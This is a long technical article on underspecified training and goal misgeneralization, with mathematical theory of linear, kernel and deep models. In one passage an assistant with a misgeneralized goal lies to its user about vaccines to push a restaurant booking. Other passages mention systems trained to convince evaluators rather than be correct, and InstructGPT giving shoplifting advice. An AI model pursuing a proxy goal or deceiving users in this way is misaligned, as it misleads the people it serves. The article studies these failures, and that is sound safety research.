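# Underdetermined directions in training data and how learned goals generalize

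## What training data can leave open

Machine-learning systems get their behavior from examples. The system is usually a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs match the examples or earn a high reward. The examples constrain the trained model only in the ways they differ from one another. Suppose every photograph of a cow in a collection shows a pasture, and no other photograph does. A classifier that detects cows and one that detects pastures then get identical scores on the collection, and the developer finds out which one training produced only when the classifier is given a photograph that shows one without the other, such as a cow on a beach.

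Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have discussed a version of this problem that arises in systems that take actions. An agent may have learned to pursue what its developers wanted, or something that merely accompanied it during training, and its behavior looks equally good in both cases until circumstances change. Stating the problem requires concepts from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

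### Underspecified training procedures

The definition of underspecification used here comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A predictor $f$ maps an input $x$ to a label $y$, and the design of the model determines the class $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors among which training can choose. Training looks for a predictor with low risk, meaning a low average error on the distribution $P$ that the training examples come from:

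$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a single example. The developer then checks the result on fresh examples from the same distribution. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ stand for the set of predictors whose risk is about as low as the procedure can reach. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. No test in distribution, that is, on inputs like those of training, separates these members from one another. Out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs, they may behave very differently.

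An epidemic model shows this with only two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infectiousness $D$. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten days of infectiousness gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.45 with four days. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 12% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and got forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the initial value of $D$ used in the fitting.

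Inductive bias is the general name for whatever leads training to produce one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ rather than another that fits the data equally well. It includes the network's architecture, the optimization method and the starting values. The result can depend partly on chance, which programmers control through the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and the other random elements of a run.

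Some failures outside the laboratory are instead what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failures, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to rely on a feature that later causes errors. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a predictor that ignores the ink scores worse on such images than one that uses it. In an underspecified failure, the good predictor has no such disadvantage. It belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$, but the data lack cases in which the right feature and the wrong one disagree. Specialists in causal inference would call this a lack of positivity, meaning that some relevant combination of circumstances has no chance of appearing in the data. A developer can fix an underspecified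 failure, unlike a structural one, without losing accuracy on data like the training data.

Retraining can partly distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. If the conflict were the only cause, two runs of an identical procedure should show the same defect, so defects that change with the random seed point to underspecification. A defect that recurs across seeds may still come from underspecification, because a strong inductive bias can lead training to the same wrong member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ every time. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing agents that ran to the end of a level instead of to the coin that earned the reward. The error recurred under different seeds, although the training levels were compatible with either goal.

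### How a direction goes unconstrained

An underdetermined direction is a way of changing a model, or its inputs, that the training data constrain little or not at all. Such directions arise in three ways.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that any real training set contains many features that never vary: no major world war is happening, clean water is cheap in rich countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Nothing in training shapes how a model should respond when one of these conditions changes.

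Other features vary a little. A low-variance direction is a combination of features that changes little across the training data, though it may change a lot in use. A model that handles it wrongly loses very little during training, and a procedure that stops near the optimum may never correct the mistake. (For linear models the loss is exactly proportional to the variance.)

The third possibility is that two features vary a great deal but always together, so their difference stays constant. If a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the training data, its output there is $(w_1+w_2)x_1$. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, which affects the output only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. A milder form of this problem occurs in medical genetics, where many genetic variants are nearly collinear because people who carry one mostly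 carry its neighbors too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for an eye trait by choosing different representatives from each cluster of such variants. The scores performed about equally well among the British people in the database, but their performance varied much more among the non-British.

The third case is the most important for goals, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a hypothetical assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life. Alice meets her friends in restaurants, as she prefers, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" lead to the same bookings. When the pandemic comes, Alice would rather have video calls, but an assistant with the first goal keeps booking tables. In the hypothetical dialogue that Shah and colleagues wrote, the assistant persuades Alice to go by falsely telling her that vaccinated people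 cannot catch the disease.

Restaurants and Alice's wishes both came up constantly in training, in many variations, so the assistant had every opportunity to become skilled at finding out about both and at bringing both about. It should therefore not show the clumsiness expected from a lack of experience. Training left open only which of the two the assistant would use its skill to pursue. The example also shows how the cases combine. The two went together in training because a third feature, the absence of a pandemic, never varied.

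### Directions in inputs, parameters, activations and behavior

The word "direction" comes from geometry, where a list of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Researchers use it when the numbers are an input's features, a model's parameters, or a model's activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. People also speak more loosely of directions in behavior, such as more or less caution.

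In a linear model, directions in the inputs correspond exactly to directions in the parameters. Changing the weights along a direction alters the output only for inputs with a component along it, so if a combination of features is missing from the data, the data do not determine the matching combination of weights. This correspondence is not guaranteed in neural networks. With a common type of unit, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged for every input, so a direction in the parameters can be completely undetermined without affecting behavior.

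Findings about one kind of direction therefore need separate support before anyone applies them to another. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed simple networks with random first layers and found that a small shift of all inputs in one particular direction could triple one network's error. The same shift barely affected a second network with equal in-distribution error, because the harmful direction depended on the first network's random weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies directions in the activations of language models that misbehave broadly after further training on narrow harmful data. Positions along a direction fitted for this purpose correlated moderately to strongly with how malicious the answers were, while positions along a direction from earlier work correlated inconsistently. Finding and naming a direction in the activations is therefore not enough to show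 that it reliably tracks behavior. Even a single agent can generalize in two ways at once. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the component estimating future reward assigned the highest value to the wall at the end of the level, but the component choosing actions moved the agent through that wall in all 114 trials in which the experimenters had made it passable.

### Goal misgeneralization

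Langosco and colleagues gave the first formal account of goal misgeneralization. An agent trains on a reward function $R$, the intended objective, and then encounters a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now collects little of the reward $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes "appearing to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule and has no goal. To count as goal misgeneralization, the agent must get low reward and its paths must be more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, the method worked as intended. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed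 agent, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The computation is intractable for large environments, and it also needs a prior probability for every possible goal, which is hard to choose sensibly.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, with or without rewards. They also require that the model still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new situation, which they test provisionally by asking whether a little extra tuning would bring them out. Under their definition, the behavior only has to be consistent with performing some task well, and the model doesn't need an inner representation of a goal or anything like a desire.

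The condition excludes loss of competence. In one of their cases, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of competence. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and kept losing reward, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters to developers. Improving a system's ability to predict the effects of its actions usually helps it in new situations, but if its goal is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing that wrong goal.

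Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates bad specification with an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct. The feedback itself favored the wrong behavior. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the specification incorrect in such cases and underspecified in cases of goal misgeneralization, and says one system can have both problems. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by scoring the unwanted behavior with the training reward. The score is high if the system is exploiting a bad reward and low if it has misgeneralized.

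The test can be hard to apply to real language models, because researchers may not know what reward a behavior would have received in training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralization, because they guessed that training had included few harmful questions. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, and the case remains undecided.

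### When training cannot tell two rewards apart

The question of when two goals are indistinguishable in training first arose in reverse, when economists and computer scientists tried to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability comes from the units of reward. It is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability is serious. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in any of the observed ones. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a spot $x$ in a maze may value only $x$, or may also place a smaller value on a spot $y$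 that it passes on the way. Moving the walls so that $y$ is near and $x$ is far would distinguish the two possibilities.

Langosco and colleagues describe how goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent only meets situations where its own objective and the intended one call for different actions after training is over. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every distribution used in training. For example, a system might learn to judge whether computer code is correct by training on a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would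 give" do equally well in training, but they lead to different labels on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues then consider a training procedure that could return any fully capable agent. They prove that, in an ambiguous environment, this procedure may return an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ elsewhere, provided that $\tilde{U}$ leads to very poor results by the standard of $U$ in some other situation. The proof assumes that the procedure does not favor any capable agent over another, but actual training has inductive biases that can favor either the intended goal or the other one. The result rules out a guarantee from feedback on behavior alone but does not give a probability of failure.

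The definition is stricter than it needs to be in another respect, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a proxy goal that agrees with the true one in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that if $\alpha$ is no larger than the margin $\varepsilon$ by which training may fall short of the best average return, then some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy in deployment. For example, if the goals differ in one training situation in a hundred and training accepts any policy whose average return is within a hundredth of the optimum, it can accept a policy that always follows the proxy. The data contain cases that distinguish the two goals, but too few to rule out the proxy.

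Ambiguity that did no harm in training can become harmful when the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that first learn a reward function from data and then act on it. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance, and the data fix only the action's average reward, say 5. Rewards of 5 for both outcomes fit the data, and so do 100 for A and −90 for B. An optimal agent acts the same under either pair as long as the odds stay equal. But in a new environment where the action always leads to A, the learned reward for it could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove this for a broad class of data sources, wherever the odds differ between the two environments. The result applies only when rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

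More varied training situations would remove much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that if an observer can design environments at will, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Developers of AI systems are in a weaker position because they would have to think of every relevant variation before deployment, including changes in conditions that have so far been constant. Some directions will stay open, and the evidence about them falls under three questions. Can anyone predict, from the data and the inductive bias, how a model will behave along an open direction? If not, can tests on finished models, run before deployment, measure what training left open? And can developers set the behavior deliberately, so that it no longer depends on a bias they did not choose?

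## Theory of linear and kernel models: what happens where the data barely vary

For linear regression, a short calculation exactly predicts how training proceeds along each direction in the data. It shows how much of its starting weights a model keeps and how much error this causes once the inputs change. Kernel models, which can fit curved functions, follow a similar rule.

### Gradient descent, one direction at a time

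A linear model computes $w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the features in the input $x$. Suppose the correct label is $w^*\cdot x$ for some unknown weights $w^*$, and that every feature averages zero. Half the mean squared error on the training distribution is then

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-w^*\cdot x)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top C\,(w-w^*),$$

where $C=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. With step size $\eta$, called the learning rate, each step is

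$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,C\,(w_t-w^*).$$

The matrix $C$ has perpendicular principal directions $u_1,\dots,u_d$ with $Cu_i=\lambda_i u_i$. The number $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the data, the variance of the training inputs along $u_i$. Let $e_i=u_i\cdot(w-w^*)$ be the error of the weights along $u_i$. Multiplying the update by $u_i$ shows that each direction develops independently of the others:

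$$e_i(t+1)=(1-\eta\lambda_i)\,e_i(t),\qquad e_i(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,e_i(0),\qquad L=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i e_i^2.$$

A spectral account uses the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, to explain what a model learns and how fast. In a direction with zero variance, each training step multiplies the weight's error by exactly 1, so the weight keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

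With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error along a direction with variance 1 by 0.9, so after 100 steps only $0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$ of it is left. Along a direction with variance 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and about 90% of the error remains. This remaining error adds little to the training loss, because the loss multiplies its square by a variance of only 0.01. If the variance along that direction rises to 1 when the model is used, the same error adds 100 times as much to the loss. Longer training would eventually remove it, but cutting the error to 1% of its initial size takes 44 steps in the first direction and about 4,600 in the second.

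If two runs train on the same data from different initial weights, subtracting one update from the other cancels $w^*$, so the difference between their weights along $u_i$ is also multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at each step. After 100 steps, almost none of the initial difference remains along the first direction, but 90% remains along the second. In linear models, a change of random seed therefore matters most along directions with small eigenvalues.

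### Two features that always agree

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both have variance 1 but are equal in every training example, and the label is their common value. The principal directions are $(1,1)$, with variance 2, and $(1,-1)$, with variance 0. Every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Three different starting points lead to three perfect fits:

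| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

If the developer wanted the label to follow $x_1$, the correct output on $(1,-1)$ is 1, and only the second starting point produces it.

The weight vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest one that fits these data perfectly. Gradient descent on a linear model always ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero and the data allow a perfect fit. Each update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component in a direction orthogonal to all of them. Such a component would make the weight vector longer without changing the fit.

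The minimum-norm solution depends on the units of the features. If the first feature is a length, recording it in feet instead of yards multiplies it by three. The training inputs become $(3z, z)$ with label $z$, and a perfect fit requires $3w_1+w_2=1$. The minimum-norm weights are then $(0.3, 0.1)$. The larger feature contributes $0.3\times 3z=0.9z$ to the prediction, or 90% of it, and the second feature contributes the rest. On the input $(3,-1)$, where the two features disagree, the model outputs 0.8, whereas the model with equal scales output 0 on the corresponding input, $(1,-1)$.

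Both features predict the label perfectly, so the data don't favor either. The larger one has greater salience, meaning that this kind of model picks it up more readily for reasons other than how well it predicts. If the scale factor is $a$, the larger feature's share is $a^2/(a^2+1)$, so even a modest difference in scale can make the model strongly favor the larger feature. Experiments on trained agents look for a similar effect of salience on what an agent pursues.

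When a model has more weights than training examples, some directions have no variance in the sample. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these a frozen subspace, in which gradient descent learns nothing. They found that low error on new inputs then requires small starting weights. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a two-layer network trained on another network's noisy outputs, where small starting weights mean that the frozen directions contribute almost nothing to the output. Nearly ignoring these directions is harmless only if the right answer does not depend on them.

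### Noise in low-variance directions

The calculation so far assumed exact labels, for which longer training always helps. Real labels contain noise, and a model trained to fit the sample as closely as possible fits some of that noise too. The resulting error in the weights is largest where the data vary least. Along a direction with variance $\lambda_i$, the best-fitting weight from $n$ examples differs from the true weight by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Stopping early keeps the weight along a low-variance direction close to its starting value, while training to the end exposes it to this error.

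Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, worked out what this costs under covariate shift, a change in which new kinds of inputs appear but the right label for each input stays the same. Let $\tilde\lambda_j$ be the variance of the new inputs along their own principal directions $\tilde u_j$. The expected squared error per new input is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\tilde\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}\,(u_i\cdot\tilde u_j)^2,$$

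where the sum leaves out training directions with zero variance. If the principal directions coincide, each one contributes its new variance divided by its old variance. Without any shift that ratio is 1 everywhere, and a low-variance direction adds no more error than any other. A test in distribution therefore gives no warning of the problem.

Eyre and colleagues call it spectral inflation when a direction varies little in training and much more in use. In one simulation, the variance of one feature fell from 5 in training to 1 in use, while the variance of another rose from 0.00001 to 40, a factor of 4 million. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error on the training sample, had a total squared error of about 2.5 million on the new inputs, whatever the true weights were.

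Their remedy, SpAR (Spectral Adapted Regressor), either keeps the learned weight along each principal direction of the new inputs or sets it to zero. Keeping the weight adds that direction's share of the noise error above, while setting it to zero adds an error of $(w^*\cdot\tilde u_j)^2\,\tilde\lambda_j$, the part of the right answer that the model then misses. This second error depends on the unknown true weights, so SpAR estimates it from the learned ones. Because noise inflates the estimate, SpAR keeps a direction only if the estimate is at least about eleven times the noise error.

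In the simulation, SpAR cut the total error from 2.5 million to about 3 when the labels depended almost entirely on the stable feature. When they depended almost entirely on the inflated feature, the error fell only to 159,000 because the adapted model ignored that feature. SpAR can detect when the data contain too little information about a direction, but it cannot supply the missing information.

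Eyre and colleagues also applied SpAR to the last layer of neural networks, which is usually linear. In a network that estimates a region's wealth from satellite images, they measured much more spectral inflation on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones. The diagnosis therefore applies to at least one real network, but SpAR's gains were small. The correlation between predictions and true values in the worst-predicted group rose from 0.497 to 0.512, well within the variation between data splits. On two tasks that involved predicting an object's angle of rotation from an image, errors fell by 0.5% to 4%. SpAR also needs unlabeled inputs from the new situation, so a developer can't use it before seeing what those inputs look like.

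*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with more weights than training examples. Such models can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, provided that a few major directions hold most of the variance and many minor ones share the rest. The model then spreads the noise so thinly over the minor directions that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

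Tang and colleagues proved that ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, keeps this protection under covariate shift if the total variance along the minor directions stays near or below its training level, however that variance is distributed among them. If the minor directions vary much more in use than in training, ridge regression's error beyond the unavoidable noise in some cases falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, achieves a rate of $1/n$.

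This faster rate requires the right answer to depend mainly on the major directions. Eyre and colleagues simulated a case where it does not. In a test without any shift, principal component regression discarded a feature that the labels depended on, and its error was 804, compared with 1.7 for ordinary least squares.

### Kernels and the order of learning

Kernel regression can learn curved functions. A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Mathematically this is linear regression on a transformed, often infinite, list of features, so the idea of a principal direction carries over. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, describe learning in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions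 $\phi_\rho$, which satisfy

$$\int p(x')\,K(x,x')\,\phi_\rho(x')\,dx'=\lambda_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x),$$

where $p$ is the training distribution. An eigenfunction is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_\rho$ plays the part of a variance. For the simplest kernel, $x\cdot x'$, the eigenfunctions are the principal directions of the data. In general they depend on both the data and the kernel, so one model may learn a pattern readily while another hardly registers it in the same data.

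Any target function that the kernel can express is a sum $\sum_\rho a_\rho\phi_\rho(x)$. After $P$ training examples, the learned function is on average

$$\sum_\rho\frac{P\lambda_\rho}{P\lambda_\rho+\kappa}\,a_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number, the same for every pattern, that depends on the kernel, the amount of data and the strength of the penalty on complicated functions. The model learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. If $P\lambda_\rho$ is ten times $\kappa$ for one pattern, the model has acquired 91% of it. At the same moment it has acquired only 9% of a pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller. As in gradient descent from zero, the missing part is simply absent from the predictions.

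Whether this order suits a task depends on where the target function lies. Canatar and colleagues measure task-model alignment by the share of the target that falls on the $\rho$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

$$C(\rho)=\frac{\sum_{\rho'\le\rho}a_{\rho'}^2}{\sum_{\rho'}a_{\rho'}^2}.$$

If $C(\rho)$ is higher for one target than for another at every $\rho$, the model's relative error is lower on the first target at every sample size. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the eigenvalues were almost the same for telling 0 from 1 as for telling 8 from 9. But $C(\rho)$ rose faster for 0 and 1, and the model needed fewer examples to learn that task.

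The kernel in this experiment came from a neural network. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it from suitably scaled random weights becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Networks of ordinary width can also learn new features, which changes the kernel during training. A target may also contain patterns with an eigenvalue of zero, which the kernel cannot express. These patterns act like noise in the labels and can make the error rise for a while as the number of training examples grows.

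Alignment describes performance in distribution. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, added the effect of a changed input distribution $\tilde p$. It enters through an overlap matrix with entries

$$O_{\rho\gamma}=\int \tilde p(x)\,\phi_\rho(x)\,\phi_\gamma(x)\,dx.$$

The overlap matrix is the identity when the two distributions are equal. For linear regression with unchanged principal directions, its diagonal entries are the ratios $\tilde\lambda_\rho/\lambda_\rho$ that also appear in SpAR's diagnosis. The matrix generalizes spectral inflation to any pattern a kernel can represent.

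A shift can also lower the error if the patterns that the model has learned badly matter less for the new inputs. For a fixed training distribution over 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9, the 2021 study found the most favorable and the most harmful test distributions. The errors of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions.

The 2021 study also solves the case of directions that are missing from the training data. If the labels depend on such directions with coefficients $\beta_\rho$, and the new inputs have variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ along them, the error includes the term $\tilde\sigma^2\sum\beta_\rho^2$, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. In one simulation with 120 features, the labels depended on 60 of them but mainly on 40. Training on inputs that varied along only those 40 left a permanent error. But with fewer than 60 examples, it still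 gave better results on the full range of inputs than training on inputs that varied along all 60, because the model had fewer weights to determine. Narrow training data can therefore be the better choice when data are scarce, even if the model will be used on a broader range of inputs.

### Equal errors with different weak points

Training data can leave a direction open even when no eigenvalue is small. In the random networks that D'Amour and colleagues analyzed, a small shift tripled one network's error and had little effect on another's, although the inputs varied equally in all directions. The data did not determine the weights because there were more weights than examples. Each network computes $f_W(x)=\theta\cdot s(Wx)$, where $s$ is a simple nonlinear function, $W$ is a fixed random matrix, and training chooses the minimum-norm $\theta$ that fits the data. The true labels are a linear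 function of the inputs. D'Amour and colleagues let the numbers of examples, units and input features grow together in fixed proportions.

In this limit the in-distribution error approaches the same value for practically every random choice of $W$, but the networks make different mistakes. Over a wide range of sizes, the mean squared difference between the outputs of two networks is nearly twice the mean squared error of either. The difference would be zero if they made the same mistakes, and twice the error if their mistakes were uncorrelated.

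To construct the harmful shift, D'Amour and colleagues took the linear part of one trained network and removed the component that points along the true coefficients. The remainder is a response to the inputs that the network acquired by accident. Moving all inputs along it changes the network's output but not the correct answer. Another network's accidental response is nearly unrelated to this one. Simulations with 80 input features agreed with the formulas, although the derivation of one formula for the second network is only a sketch.

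Someone who knows $W$ and the training data can calculate the weak direction of a particular network. Without inspecting the finished model, they can still predict from the data and the training procedure that such a direction exists and how much damage a shift along it does, but not where it points.

### When the relation between input and label changes

Concept shift, unlike covariate shift, changes the relation between inputs and labels after training, so learning a direction well can be worse than not learning it. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) calculated this effect for ridge regression in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, using the best penalty for the training distribution.

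The main result follows from comparing two extremes. Let all features have variance 1, and let the true coefficients be $\beta$ in training and $\tilde\beta$ in use. With no data, the model predicts zero and its error is $\|\tilde\beta\|^2$. With unlimited data it learns $\beta$ exactly, and its error is $\|\beta-\tilde\beta\|^2$. The second number is smaller only if

$$r\cos\theta>\tfrac12,$$

where $r$ is the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by that of $\beta$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the error moves steadily from one extreme to the other as data accumulate, so below this threshold every additional example does harm. For instance, suppose some features keep their meaning while the rest become irrelevant. More data then helps only if the lasting features carried more than half of the signal in training.

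Differences in variance between features affect when the error rises and falls as training data accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues considered two groups of features that carried equally strong signals in training, one with ten times the variance of the other. If the low-variance group's relation to the target changes strongly enough between training and test, the error first falls with more data and later rises. The model first learns from the high-variance features, which remain valid, and needs a large sample to learn the low-variance relation that no longer holds at test. If the high-variance group's relation changes instead, the error rises early and falls later.

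Learning slowly in low-variance directions therefore hurts a model under covariate shift, when the right answer depends on those directions, but protects it under concept shift. One cannot tell from the training variances which kind of shift will occur.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained the transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the input, then changed the function for the final question. The errors matched the theory's predictions for features of equal variance, and under strong concept shift, more examples in the input made the answers worse. Experiments on images of digits and clothing showed the same qualitative pattern.

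### What the proofs assume

The formulas for gradient descent and minimum-norm solutions are exact, as are the theorems of Eyre and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues under their stated conditions. The theorem behind SpAR requires the true weights and the new inputs to lie in the span of the training inputs, so it does not cover directions that are wholly absent from training. Both kernel studies by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Their formulas still predicted average errors accurately, in some simulations even with only a few training examples.

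These calculations all use squared error and assume that the features or kernel stay fixed during training. Calculating the error after a shift also requires knowing how the inputs or the true relation will change, which a developer usually does not know. The calculations are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the variances in the training data change as the agent learns because its actions help determine which situations it meets.

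A linear model has no goals, but the closest counterpart to two goals that training cannot separate is a pair of features that always agree in the training data. The theory predicts that training from small weights favors the feature with the larger scale. Applying this to a neural network would require knowing which internal features represent the intended goal and its rival, and how large each one is. The theory also assumes the features are given in advance, whereas a deep network forms them during training. Extending the proved results about prediction errors to the goals of large language models therefore remains a conjecture.

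## Theory of deep networks: what decides when the data do not

A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple units, so its output is a complicated function of its weights, and the formulas for linear models do not apply to it directly. They apply approximately to extremely wide networks, through the neural tangent kernel. For practical networks, researchers have proposed several other explanations of why training reaches one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

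### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a training step adjusts the weights to correct the output for one example $x'$. The same adjustment changes the output for other inputs too, and the neural tangent kernel measures by how much:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how strongly the output at $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. If two inputs have similar gradients, correcting the output at one also shifts the output at the other in the same direction. The kernel is the inner product of the two gradients. It normally changes during training, and stays fixed only in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, with squared error and very small steps, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the factor $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$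 for linear models.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this result for two-layer networks of finite width. Given enough units and examples, the training error along eigendirections with eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$ falls at least as fast as $2(1-\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps, down to a small remainder. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the leading eigenfunctions are low-degree polynomials, which vary slowly. A fairly narrow network can learn these, while rapidly varying functions need more units and training steps. Researchers call this preference for slowly varying functions spectral bias.

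The theorem covers only the training examples. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) extends it to the whole input distribution and to deep networks of several common designs. Its bound holds up to a chosen stopping time, and a later stopping time requires a wider network and more examples. The order of learning depends on the architecture and the input distribution but not on the labels.

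"Outside the training set" means new inputs from the same distribution. The theorem bounds the average error over that distribution, so a network can satisfy the bound and still make large errors on inputs that are very rare in training. The theorem therefore does not bound the damage if the patterns it identifies as slow to learn become important later.

According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), the leading eigenvectors of the kernel in very deep, nearly linearized networks align with the principal modes of the rescaled dataset. In that limit, a deep network learns low-variance directions late, as a linear model does.

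Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, describe a case where correlations in the data hide what a network has failed to learn. The target is the product of $d$ numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. If the numbers in each training example are all equal and $d$ is even, the product is always 1, so a model that outputs 1 for every input gets a perfect score. Lavie and Ringel prove that when the learned function is instead judged on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel model of a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$ to learn the target, whatever the training distribution.

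### Where spectral predictions fail

Even for a fixed kernel, the standard spectral formulas are sometimes wrong. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) studies a model that learns whether a single number $x$ is positive. The density of training examples is proportional to $|x|$, so few lie near the boundary. With almost no penalty on complicated functions, the spectral formula predicts that the error falls as $P^{-4/3}$, where $P$ is the number of examples, but the paper proves that it falls only as $P^{-1}$. A thousand times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 1,000, while the formula predicts 10,000.

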